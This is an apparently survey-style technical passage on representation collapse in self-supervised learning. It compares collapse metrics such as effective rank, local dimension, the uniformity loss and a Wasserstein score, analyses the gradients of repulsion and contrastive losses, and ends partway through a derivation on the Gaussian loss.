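BYOL has the highest effective rank but the lowest local dimension. LDReg is designed to raise the local dimension by subtracting a small multiple of its average logarithm from the training loss. The logarithm stops a few vectors with very large local dimensions from dominating the average. LDReg raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points for BYOL, 0.5 for SimCLR and 0.3 for the tuned version of SimCLR. This fits the idea that local collapse was lowering BYOL's accuracy, although BYOL was already the most accurate of the three without LDReg.

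*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) provides broader support for the measure. Across 260 vision models, intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest neighbours predicted accuracy more reliably than the other label-free measures did, but its reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective. The estimator used in the study somewhat underestimates dimensions above about 20. Random noise is also a problem, because adding it to every vector raises the local dimension without adding information.

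### The uniformity loss as a metric

Wang and Isola's uniformity loss measures how evenly unit vectors cover the sphere:

L = log [average over pairs of exp(−t‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)]

The constant t is usually 2. At complete collapse, every distance is zero, every exponential is 1, and L = log 1 = 0. If all pairs are perpendicular, every squared distance is 2 and L = log e⁻⁴ = −4. Wang and Isola prove that L is 0 only when the output is constant and reaches its minimum only when the distribution is uniform.

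The minimum loss depends on the dimension. It is −1.57 on a circle and −2.08 on an ordinary sphere, and it approaches −4 as the dimension grows. A loss of −2 would therefore be nearly perfect in three dimensions but poor in 256. These limits apply to whole distributions, and a small sample can fall below them. Two opposite vectors, for example, give −8.

For large d, a short calculation gives the minimum and shows why the loss responds so weakly to dimensional collapse. The squared distance between two unit vectors with cosine c is 2 − 2c, so with t = 2 each pair contributes e⁻⁴ · e⁴ᶜ. For random directions, c is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the average of e⁴ᶜ is then e^(8/d). Hence

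L ≈ −4 + 8/d

In 256 dimensions this is −3.97. If we set 80% of the coordinates to zero and rescale the vectors to length one, about 51 dimensions remain and the loss is −3.84, a change of only 0.13 on a scale that runs from 0 to about −4. With 8 dimensions left, it is still −3.08. *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same insensitivity in simulations with 200 to 1,000 dimensions.

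The loss is therefore good at detecting complete collapse, or collapse to a handful of dimensions, but not milder collapse. This limitation applies to its use as a metric and may not carry over to training, which depends on the loss's gradient.

### Four requirements for a uniformity metric

Fang and colleagues list four properties that a uniformity metric should have. They use the negative of the loss as the metric, so a higher score means more uniform vectors.

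| Change to the vectors | What the score should do | What the negative uniformity loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder them | Stay the same | Stays the same |
| Add an exact copy of every vector | Stay the same | Falls |
| Repeat every coordinate, so z becomes (z, z) | Fall | Rises |
| Add k zeros to every vector | Fall | Stays the same |

The uniformity loss fails the last three, but some of these failures are more serious than others. Copying the vectors adds pairs at distance zero, which makes the set look less uniform. The effect is small with 1,000 perpendicular vectors, where the loss rises from −4 to −3.97, but larger with 10, where it rises to −2.66. This happens because the usual formula leaves out the pairing of each vector with itself. Wang and Isola also give a version that includes these pairs, and copying does not change its value.

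Repeating the coordinates doubles every squared distance, so the loss falls and the vectors appear more uniform. This happens only because (z, z) has length √2 and Fang and colleagues do not rescale it to unit length in their proof. With rescaling, the distances and the score don't change, which still fails the requirement because the score should fall. But the rescaled vectors are rotated versions of z followed by zeros, so the third requirement becomes a special case of the fourth. Most of the theoretical case against the uniformity loss therefore depends on the requirement about zeros.

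### The Wasserstein replacement

Fang and colleagues propose a metric that meets all four requirements. It is based on the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass can move to turn one distribution into another. Ideally, the metric would compare the features with the uniform distribution on the sphere, but that is hard to compute, so they make two approximations.

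They replace the uniform distribution in m dimensions with a Gaussian that has mean zero and variance 1/m in every direction. A single coordinate of a random unit vector does approach this Gaussian as m grows, and they find the match reasonable from about 16 dimensions. They also assume that the features themselves are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance is then

W₂ = √(‖μ‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√m) tr Σ^½)

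Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances along the perpendicular directions of the spectrum, and tr Σ^½ is the sum of their square roots. A lower value means more uniform features.

For unit vectors, ‖μ‖² + tr Σ = 1, so the formula for W₂ simplifies to √(2 − (2/√m) tr Σ^½). W₂ ranges from 0 for an even spectrum to √2 ≈ 1.41 at complete collapse. If the vectors spread evenly over a fraction q of the dimensions, it equals √(2 − 2√q). Setting 80% of the coordinates to zero therefore raises W₂ from 0 to 1.05 for any m, while the uniformity loss barely changes. Fang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100 that had nearly equal uniformity losses, −3.81 and −3.86, but W₂ values of 0.98 and 0.28.

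Because of the Gaussian assumption, W₂ depends only on the mean and the covariance matrix. Suppose a network maps thousands of images to just four points on a circle, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with equal numbers at each. The mean is zero and both variances are 0.5, so W₂ is 0, a perfect score, but the uniformity loss is −1.35, which is worse than the best possible −1.57. The winding curve in 256 dimensions also has a W₂ of 0. For unit vectors, W₂ is in effect another summary of the spectrum, so it cannot detect clumps or curves that leave the spectrum even.

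### Should padding with zeros lower the score?

Fang and colleagues defend this requirement with a geometric example. Points spread evenly around a circle are perfectly uniform on that circle. Adding a zero to each vector turns the circle into a ring around an ordinary sphere, leaving most of the sphere empty. Points spread evenly over the sphere should score higher than this ring. If a perfect score is the same in every dimension, the ring must also score lower than the original circle.

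The argument depends on that last condition, which the uniformity loss does not meet because its best value is lower on a sphere than on a circle. There is also a good reason to reject the requirement. Adding zeros changes no distance or dot product, so k-NN accuracy stays the same and a linear probe can make the same predictions. A measure of how useful the features are should therefore stay the same too. Effective rank does not change, so it would also fail this requirement.

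The disagreement seems to be about what the metric is for. W₂ depends on the fraction of the available space the features use, while effective rank counts the dimensions in use. If one network uses all of its 256 dimensions evenly and another uses 300 of its 512 evenly, W₂ is 0 for the first and 0.68 for the second, although the second uses more dimensions. The fraction is useful for finding wasted capacity but misleading for comparing networks of different widths.

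The stronger criticism is that the uniformity loss responds too weakly, which is a problem even if one rejects the requirement. For vectors of the same width, the loss moves from −3.97 to −3.84, which is the right direction but too small a change to be useful. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their four properties may not fully describe an ideal metric.

### Good scores for bad features

None of these measures depends on what the features represent. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank, and that multiplying the features by a matrix can change their spectrum arbitrarily. Their alternative, also called LiDAR, compares the variation between images (covariance Σ_b) with the variation between altered copies of one image (Σ_w). It is the effective rank of

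Σ_w^(−½) Σ_b Σ_w^(−½)

The measure gives little weight to directions in which copies of one image differ as much as different images do, so noise contributes less to it than to RankMe.

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested such measures on artificial images generated from three known numbers, so it was possible to check what the network had learned. In nine of ten runs, the numbers suddenly became harder to recover from the features and stayed that way. RankMe rose over the same period, so someone watching only for a fall in rank would have concluded that training was going well. Eight of the eleven label-free signals, including LiDAR in its standard form, were better for the runs that had declined than for comparable runs that hadn't. The networks were small and used one training method, and the features may still have contained the information in a form that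 the probes could not recover.

Wang found a similar failure in a language model trained for 1,000 steps on the same eight examples. Its loss on new text was 75% higher than that of a normally trained copy, but its effective rank was also higher, at 329 compared with the copy's 175. A rising rank is therefore weak evidence that the features are improving, though a low rank can be a useful warning.

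### Which measure detects which collapse?

The table below gives the values of the formulas for unit vectors in 256 dimensions, assuming a very large sample. The tight cluster is a round cloud with 1% of the variance of the uniform distribution. The local dimensions are exact values, but an estimate from a real dataset would be far below 255.

| Arrangement | Mean cosine | Effective rank | RankMe | Local dimension | Uniformity loss | W₂ |
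|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 256 | 256 | 255 | −3.97 | 0 |
| Single point | 1 | undefined | 1 | undefined | 0 | 1.41 |
| Tight cluster | 0.99 | 255 | 59 | 255 | −0.04 | 1.34 |
| Two opposite points | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | −0.69 | 1.37 |
| 80% of coordinates zero | 0 | 51 | 51 | 50 | −3.84 | 1.05 |
| Winding curve | 0 | 256 | 256 | 1 | −3.9 | 0 |

Mean cosine and effective rank are useful together because each detects failures that the other misses. Mean cosine detects the tight cluster, while effective rank detects the two opposite points and the zeroed coordinates. W₂ detects all three failures with one number but does not show which one has occurred. Only the local dimension clearly separates the winding curve from the uniform distribution.

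## How does a repulsion loss spread features over the sphere?

The uniformity loss barely changes when features lose some of their dimensions, so it is a poor measure of dimensional collapse. Training, however, depends on the gradient of the loss, which determines how hard each vector pushes on the others.

### From a batch to a loss

Suppose a network outputs (2, 0), (3, 4) and (0, −5) for three images. Wang and Isola turn a batch like this into a uniformity loss in four steps:

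1. Divide each vector by its length. This gives A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, −1).
2. Compute the squared distance between every two vectors. It is 0.8 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3.6 for B and C.
3. Multiply each squared distance by −t and take the exponential. With t = 2, the results are 0.202, 0.018 and 0.0007.
4. Average the results and take the logarithm. The average is 0.074 and the loss is −2.61.

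A and B are the closest pair and contribute 91% of the sum, so the loss mainly pushes those two apart.

To keep copies of one image together, Wang and Isola add an alignment loss, usually the average squared distance between the embeddings z and z⁺ of a positive pair, and train on a weighted sum:

L = average of ‖z − z⁺‖² + λ · L_uniform

The repulsion loss is the average of L_uniform over the first copies and L_uniform over the second copies, so two copies of the same image never repel each other.

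### The push between two vectors

Differentiating the uniformity loss shows that gradient descent moves each vector zᵢ in the direction

2t Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(−t‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) / S

and S is the sum of the exponentials over all pairs in the batch. The difference zᵢ − zⱼ points from zⱼ to zᵢ, so every other vector pushes zᵢ directly away from itself. The weight wᵢⱼ is the pair's share of the sum, and it falls quickly with distance. With t = 2, the exponential is about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.018 at a distance of 1.41, where the vectors are perpendicular. The nearer pair has 33 times the weight.

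The pushes themselves differ less, because only the part of a push along the sphere's surface can turn a unit vector. For two vectors at an angle θ, that part of zᵢ − zⱼ has length sin θ, which is 0.48 when the vectors are 0.5 apart and 1 when they are perpendicular. The nearer vector therefore pushes 16 times as hard, not 33 times.

The constant t sets the range of the repulsion. With t = 2, the push is strongest at a distance of about 0.48 (an angle of 28 degrees) and weakens at shorter and longer distances. The peak is at 0.66 with t = 1 and at 0.25 with t = 8. In 128 dimensions, few random pairs come that close. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.088, and with t = 2, a pair one standard deviation closer than average has only e^(4 × 0.088), or 1.4 times, the typical weight. Once the vectors cover the sphere, each one therefore pushes on all the others almost equally.

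The length of a vector before normalization also matters, even though the loss does not depend on it. If the network outputs h and z = h/‖h‖, the gradient for h is

(1/‖h‖)(I − zzᵀ) ∂L/∂z

The bracket removes the part of the gradient that points along h, leaving a step tangent to the sphere. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues derive this form for the contrastive loss in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), and it holds for any loss that depends only on cosines. A step at right angles to h always makes h longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 4 units sideways ends up with length 5. Longer vectors turn more slowly, because the gradient is smaller and a step of a given size turns them less. If h is ten times longer, a step turns it by about a hundredth of the angle.

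In a simulation with a two-layer network, Draganov and colleagues found that vectors in dense regions tended to be the longest. This would slow repulsion most where the vectors are most crowded.

### Leaving the collapsed state

At complete collapse, every difference zᵢ − zⱼ is zero, so the gradient is zero. The uniformity loss is at its maximum, but gradient descent cannot leave this point unless the vectors differ slightly. While the differences are small, all the weights are nearly equal, and each vector moves away from the batch average at a speed proportional to its distance from that average. The differences therefore grow exponentially, taking about as long to grow from a millionth to a thousandth as from a thousandth to nearly 1.

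*Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues, 2024) studies points that attract each other under the same kind of exponential potential, and proves that in three or more dimensions, complete collapse is the only local maximum of the potential. For a repulsion loss, any other arrangement with zero gradient, such as two opposite clumps, must therefore be a saddle point or a minimum. The theorem does not rule out poor local minima.

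Adding the alignment loss can make collapse stable. Let V be the total variance of the embeddings and φ the share of V that comes from differences between copies of the same image. Near collapse, the uniformity loss is approximately −2tV and the alignment loss is 2φV. If alignment has weight a and uniformity has weight u, the total is

2V(aφ − tu)

Spreading out lowers this total only if a/u is less than t/φ. For instance, with t = 2 and φ = 0.5, the limit is 4. Wang and Isola found that all inputs collapsed to one vector when they weighted alignment much more heavily than uniformity. Ratios below about 4 worked well. They did not report φ, so the match may be a coincidence.

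### Why the uniform distribution is the minimum

The main idea behind Wang and Isola's proof that only the uniform distribution minimizes the loss fits in a few lines. Write I(μ, ν) for the average of the Gaussian potential exp(−t‖x − y‖²) when x comes from distribution μ and y from distribution ν, and let σ be the uniform distribution. Because σ looks the same from every point on the sphere, I(μ, σ) = I(σ, σ) for every μ. Hence

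I(μ, μ) − I(σ, σ) = I(μ, μ) − 2I(μ, σ) + I(σ, σ)

For a Gaussian potential, the right-hand side is the square of a distance between μ and σ called the maximum mean discrepancy, so it is positive unless the two distributions are the same. *Equilibrium measures for anisotropic exponential interaction energies with applications to transformers* (Kachaiev, Burger and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for a broader family of potentials and concludes that distributions whose energy approaches the minimum must converge to the minimizer.

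This kind of closeness can still hide a lot of dimensional collapse. When most cosines are small, expanding the exponential gives

L_uniform ≈ −2t + 2t‖m‖² + 2t² Σₖ λₖ²

where m is the average embedding and the λₖ are the variances in the spectrum. The second term pushes the average towards zero, and the third evens out the spectrum. With t = 2 and k directions of equal variance, this reduces to the earlier formula, −4 + 8/k. Going from 10 directions to 11 lowers it by 0.07, but going from 51 to 52 lowers it by only 0.003. The gradient is therefore weak for the same reason as the metric: the reward for each extra dimension soon becomes tiny.

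The alignment loss can outweigh that reward. Suppose a network uses k directions equally and could start using another. With t = 2 and equal weights on the two losses, the expansion implies that using the new direction lowers the total loss only if its noise share (the fraction of its variance that comes from differences between copies) is less than 8/k above that of the existing directions. This margin is about 16 percentage points for k = 51 and 4 for k = 200. A direction can therefore stay collapsed even if different images vary along it much more than copies of one image do.

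*What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues, 2022) derives a condition of the same form for the contrastive loss in linear networks, with the average squared length of the embeddings fixed at 1. In its model, the margin is 2/k.

### What finite data and batches can reach

A finite dataset cannot produce a perfectly uniform distribution if alignment is also perfect, because all copies of an image then share one vector and N images give at most N points. Data that varies in fewer dimensions than the sphere cannot cover it either. For finite sets, Wang and Isola prove only that the best arrangements of N points approach the uniform distribution as N grows.

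Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning*, prove that for several contrastive losses, the best arrangement of a batch of up to d + 1 images in d dimensions is a regular simplex. A regular simplex generalizes the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Every two vectors are equally far apart, unlike in a random sample of the sphere. For b images, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(b − 1), which is −1 for two images and −0.11 for ten.

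A large dataset cannot satisfy this condition for every batch at once. In 128 dimensions, at most 129 vectors can have negative cosines with one another. Each update therefore moves its batch towards an arrangement that updates on other batches will disturb. According to *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025), training on batches instead of the full dataset makes the cosines between different images uneven, and smaller batches push the images within them further apart.

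When the loss repels an image from only one other image, each update pushes their vectors toward opposite points on the sphere. Choosing the other image at random can correct for this. Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss, averaged over all random choices of that image, is lowest for an encoder with perfect alignment and uniformity, provided one exists.

### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss combines the pull and the push in one formula. For an embedding z, its partner z⁺ and M other images z₁, …, z_M, usually called negatives, it is

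ℓ = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(z·zᵢ/τ)) ]

where τ is the temperature. Suppose z has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and cosines of 0.5 and 0 with two negatives. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1, and the loss is −log(6.05/9.77) = 0.48.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that each negative's share of the push is proportional to the exponential of its similarity divided by τ. In the example, the nearer negative accounts for 73% of the push at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.1. The paper also shows that the derivative for the partner's similarity equals in size the sum of the derivatives for the negatives. Both become small once the partner is much more similar than every negative. The uniformity loss's weights do not shrink in this way, because they always sum to 1 over the batch.

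As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative matters, and Wang and Liu found that a model trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. At very high temperatures, all negatives count equally and the loss only lowers their average cosine. A model trained this way performed much worse than one trained with the ordinary loss, but became competitive when Wang and Liu restricted the repulsion to the nearest negatives. The expansion above suggests why the unrestricted loss did worse. When t is small, the term for the average embedding is much larger than the term that evens out the spectrum, so the loss prevents complete collapse but does little to prevent dimensional collapse.

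With many negatives, the loss separates into a pull and a push. Wang and Isola prove that as M grows, ℓ averaged over the data, minus log M, approaches

−(1/τ) E[z·z⁺] + E_z[ log E_z′[ exp(z·z′/τ) ] ]

where E is an average and z′ is the embedding of a random image. Perfect alignment minimizes the first term, and a uniform distribution minimizes the second. The error shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2), as it does for most averages of random samples, so 100 times as many negatives reduce it about tenfold.

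Wang and Isola's bound on the error is weak at low temperatures because it includes the term e^(2/τ)/M. With M = 65,536 negatives, this term is 0.0008 at τ = 0.5 but about 7,400 at τ = 0.1, where the loss itself cannot exceed about 31. The real error may be far smaller than the bound.

*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient also converges, which matters more for training. The proof assumes that the negatives are independent samples, but most systems use the other images in the batch as negatives.

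### Temperature and the place of the logarithm

For unit vectors, exp(z·z′/τ) equals a constant times exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2τ)). The temperature therefore corresponds to

t = 1/(2τ)

The usual t = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, and t = 5 to a temperature of 0.1. Temperature also sets the weight of alignment, since −z·z⁺/τ is t times the squared distance between the partners, minus a constant. With a = t and u = 1, the condition for escaping complete collapse becomes φ < 1, so some spreading lowers the loss unless all the variation is noise.

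Ziyin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear networks without normalization. In their expansion around collapse, the pull between copies exactly cancels the part of the repulsion that comes from augmentation. They conclude that strong augmentation alone cannot cause dimensional collapse in the setting Jing and colleagues studied. The disagreement probably comes from Jing and colleagues' assumption that the matrix X stays fixed while the weights shrink. However, Ziyin and colleagues find that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can collapse directions in which the data varies little.

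The remaining difference between the two losses is the place of the logarithm. The uniformity loss averages over all pairs and then takes the logarithm. The contrastive loss averages over the negatives of one image, takes the logarithm, and only then averages over images. In the uniformity loss, each pair competes with every other pair in the batch, so crowded regions account for most of the push. The contrastive loss compares each vector's pairs with one another, which gives isolated vectors more influence. The three vectors from the beginning show the effect at t = 2:

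| Pair | Weight with the logarithm outside | Weight with the logarithm inside |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 91% | 64% |
| A and C | 8% | 35% |
| B and C | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Both versions have the same minimizer. When the vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere, the inner average is the same for every vector, so taking the logarithm before or after the outer average gives the same result. But moving the logarithm inside both averages would cancel the exponential and leave only the average cosine, which two equal clumps on opposite sides of the sphere also minimize.

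### Repulsion as entropy

The contrastive repulsion term also has a statistical meaning. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p(z), where p is its density, and on the sphere it is highest for the uniform distribution. To estimate the density from N embeddings, we can place a smooth bump on each one and average the bumps. If the bump has the shape exp(z·z′/τ), known as a von Mises–Fisher density, then

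(1/N) Σᵢ log[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ] = −Ĥ + log Z

where Ĥ is the estimated entropy and Z is a constant. Minimizing the repulsion term is therefore the same as maximizing the estimated entropy. A lower temperature corresponds to narrower bumps.

The uniformity loss takes the logarithm after averaging, so it corresponds to quadratic Rényi entropy, which gives dense regions more weight than ordinary entropy does. *Designing labeled graph classifiers by exploiting the Rényi entropy* (2014) describes how to estimate this entropy from Gaussian functions of pairwise differences. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the Rényi estimate cannot exceed the ordinary entropy estimate when both use the same bumps. *Separating common from salient patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) also treats the uniformity loss as a bound on an entropy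 term.

In high dimensions, the estimate can be very poor. With 256 evenly spread vectors in 128 dimensions and τ = 0.1, a vector's own bump contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to the sum at its location, while the other 255 bumps together contribute about 380. The vector's own bump makes up 98% of the estimated density there, so the estimate gives little information about how crowded the region is.

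High entropy also does not guarantee that similar images lie near each other. Wang and Liu point out that swapping the positions of two images, along with their copies, leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. The loss would be just as low if a cat image were surrounded by images of cars, so any meaningful grouping of different images has to come from the network and the augmentation.

Cai and colleagues use entropy to argue that uniformity does not simply oppose alignment. They hold fixed a function U(z) that measures how poor alignment is at each point of the sphere, and find that the best density is proportional to e^(−U(z)/τ). At low temperatures, the vectors concentrate where alignment is good, and entropy spreads them out within that region. If alignment is equally good everywhere, the density is uniform. In real training, U changes along with the encoder, so the result describes the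 balance between the two terms better than how training reaches it.

### Batch size and cost

A batch of b images has b(b − 1)/2 pairs, which is 32,640 for 256 images and about 8.4 million for 4,096. Storing the full table of similarities for a batch of 65,536 would take about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) avoids this by computing the similarities in small tiles and keeping only running totals, but the number of similarities to compute still grows with the square of the batch size.

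Koromilas and colleagues explain that a small batch makes the gradient of the contrastive loss noisier and also changes the expected loss, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. The uniformity loss also takes a logarithm, so it has a similar bias. Without the logarithm, the average potential has the same expected value at every batch size, so batch size affects only the noise in the gradient.

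Small batches also contain few near neighbours. In a dataset of a million images, a random batch of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of a given image's 100 nearest neighbours, compared with about 34% for a batch of 4,096. A large t or a low temperature concentrates the push on the nearest vectors in the batch, but in a small batch even the nearest vectors may be far away.

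## Do different repulsion losses lead to the same arrangement?

Different repulsion losses can lead to very different arrangements, even though all of them push close vectors apart. Only the uniform distribution minimizes the uniformity loss, which uses a Gaussian function of distance. Some other losses are as low for a few tight clusters as they are for the uniform distribution.

The table compares five alternatives with the Gaussian function. θ is the angle between two unit vectors, and r = 2 sin(θ/2) is the distance between them. The push is the rate at which a pair's contribution to the loss falls as the angle widens, so a negative value means the pair is pulled together. Values are mainly comparable within a row, because changing the weight on a loss rescales its whole row.

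| Loss | Contribution of a pair | Push at 5° | Push at 30° | Push at 90° | Push at 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | cos θ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared cosine | cos² θ | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Inverse distance | 1/r | 131 | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| KoLeo (nearest neighbour only) | −log r | 11.5 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Threshold at 0.9 | max(0, cos θ − 0.9)/0.1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
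| Gaussian, t = 2 | exp(−2r²) | 0.34 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

### Four points on a circle

Four points are enough to show how the losses differ. They can form a square, two opposite clusters of two points each, two such clusters at right angles, or a narrow fan at 0, 26, 52 and 78 degrees. The next table gives each loss averaged over the six pairs, except KoLeo, which is averaged over the four points. The Gaussian row includes the logarithm of the uniformity loss.

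| Loss | Square | Opposite clusters | Clusters at right angles | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | −0.333 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.689 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.537 |
| Inverse distance | 0.638 | infinite | infinite | 1.62 |
| KoLeo | −0.347 | infinite | infinite | 0.799 |
| Threshold at 0.9 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Gaussian, t = 2 | −4.40 | −1.10 | −1.06 | −0.89 |

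The square has the lowest value in every row, but it is the sole minimum in only three. Opposite clusters tie with it on mean cosine, clusters at right angles on mean squared cosine, and the fan on the threshold loss. The Gaussian loss is higher for the fan than for either pair of clusters because, at t = 2, the Gaussian term is still 0.67 for points 26 degrees apart, compared with 1 for identical points. Inverse distance and KoLeo are far lower for the fan than for the clusters.

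### Mean cosine

The mean cosine of N unit vectors depends only on their average, m. The squared length of their sum is N²‖m‖², and it also equals N (each vector's product with itself) plus the products of all the different pairs. Hence

mean cosine = (N‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

The minimum mean cosine is −1/(N − 1), and every arrangement whose average vector m is zero reaches it. The mean cosine stays at −0.333 as we flatten the square into a thinner rectangle and finally into two opposite clusters. The loss pushes every vector in the same direction, −m, and stops pushing when m reaches zero.

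Spherical variance, 1 − ‖m‖, has the same weakness, as *Keep your distance* (Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae, 2025) points out. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues, 2026) still recommends reporting it during training because it takes little computation.

### The repulsion loss of the Contraction Mapping Model

The Contraction Mapping Model is a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by updating a hidden state many times. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, train it with several losses, including a "hyperspherical repulsion loss" meant to prevent collapse. They compute it as follows:

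1. Take the hidden state for one puzzle, which has S positions with D numbers each, and write it as a single vector of S × D coordinates.
2. Divide the vector by its length to get a unit vector u.
3. Compute the dot product of every two vectors in a batch of B puzzles.
4. Average the squares of these dot products, leaving out each vector's product with itself.

L_rep = 1/(B(B − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)²

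This is the mean squared cosine. Es'kin and Smorkalov explain that squaring penalizes parallel and opposite vectors equally and pushes vectors to be perpendicular. They also describe the result as a uniform distribution of features, but uniformity is a different goal from perpendicularity.

For two vectors, the Gaussian loss is lowest when they point in opposite directions, and the squared cosine is lowest when they are at right angles. If they start 120 degrees apart, the Gaussian loss pushes them further apart, while the squared cosine pulls them back to 90. In *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential*, Ehler and Okoudjou (2011) write out the squared cosine's force and show that it repels vectors less than 90 degrees apart and attracts vectors more than 90 degrees apart.

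Neither goal is always better. Opposite vectors are as far apart as possible, so they are easy to distinguish, but they lie on one line. Perpendicular vectors are closer together but span two dimensions.

### What the squared cosine measures

For a large dataset, the mean squared cosine depends only on the second-moment matrix

S = E[uuᵀ]

where E is the average over all inputs. S equals the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ, so the two are the same when the average vector m is zero. If u and v are the vectors of two independently chosen inputs, then

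E[(u·v)²] = E[tr(uuᵀvvᵀ)] = tr(S²) = ‖S‖²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖S‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The loss is therefore the squared norm of S.

Its lower limit follows in two steps. Each u has length one, so tr S = E[‖u‖²] = 1, and the eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d of S are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1 = (Σₖ sₖ)² ≤ d Σₖ sₖ², and therefore

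‖S‖² ≥ 1/d

Equality holds exactly when every eigenvalue is 1/d. S is then the identity matrix divided by d, and the second moment is called isotropic.

The uniform distribution has an isotropic second moment, but so do many others:

- Put the inputs in d clusters of equal size, one on each coordinate axis.
- Spread them along the winding curve in 256 dimensions, where every output encodes only one number.
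- In two dimensions, place them at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which leaves more than half of the circle empty.

All of these reach the minimum of 1/d. The clusters do so with only d distinct outputs, however many inputs there are.

The gradient does not help break up the clusters. The total push on a vector u is proportional to the component of −Su tangent to the sphere. When S is isotropic, Su = u/d, which is parallel to u, so this component is zero. If two vectors in the same cluster moved slightly apart, they would repel each other, but the pull from the other clusters would exactly balance that repulsion.

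Two clusters at right angles also count as dimensional collapse by the usual covariance measure. After subtracting the mean, all the vectors lie on one line, so the covariance eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0 and the effective rank is 1. This matters less in higher dimensions, where d clusters on the axes still have an effective rank of d − 1.

The squared cosine loss generally counteracts dimensional collapse. If the vectors spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the loss is 1/k, so its inverse is the number of directions in use. As with the Gaussian loss, the reduction in loss from each extra direction soon becomes small, falling from 0.009 for the eleventh to 0.0004 for the fifty-second.

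### The Welch bound and small batches

In a batch, the loss leaves out each vector's product with itself, which changes the limit. If S_B is the second-moment matrix of the batch,

L_rep = (B‖S_B‖² − 1) / (B − 1)

For B ≥ d, the inequality ‖S_B‖² ≥ 1/d gives

L_rep ≥ (B − d) / (d(B − 1))

With four points in two dimensions, the limit is (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 0.333, the value in the table. This is a form of the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974 for designing communication signals that interfere little with one another. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) proves it with the same trace argument. The largest squared cosine cannot be below the average, so the bound also applies to the worst pair. Among 512 vectors in 256 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.044 in absolute value.

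When the batch is no larger than the dimension, its vectors can all be perpendicular to each other, and the loss can reach zero. Ehler and Okoudjou cite a theorem that perpendicular sets are the only minimizers in this case. For larger batches, the minimizers are the "tight frames", the sets with an isotropic second moment. *Frames for subspaces of ℂᴺ* (2014) adds that every local minimizer is also global, so vectors that can move freely cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The same holds for vectors confined to a subspace, but the lowest loss they can reach is the minimum for that subspace's dimension.

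The Contraction Mapping Model falls in the small-batch case. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so with 512 numbers per cell the flattened vector would have 41,472 coordinates, far more than the number of puzzles in an ordinary batch. Two random directions in that many dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/41,472, or about 0.00002. The loss is therefore close to its minimum once the vectors of different puzzles point in unrelated directions.

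Flattening also allows the vectors inside each puzzle to collapse without penalty, because the loss only separates whole puzzles. Suppose the 512-dimensional vector in every cell of every puzzle is a multiple of one fixed vector w. The puzzles then differ only in their 81 multipliers. Up to 81 puzzles can still be exactly perpendicular, with a loss of zero, even though each cell uses only one of its 512 dimensions.

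### Why the Gaussian loss rules out clusters

The Gaussian function contains every power of the cosine. If c is the cosine of two unit vectors,

exp(−tr²) = e^(−2t) · (1 + 2tc + (2tc)²/2 + (2tc)³/6 + …)

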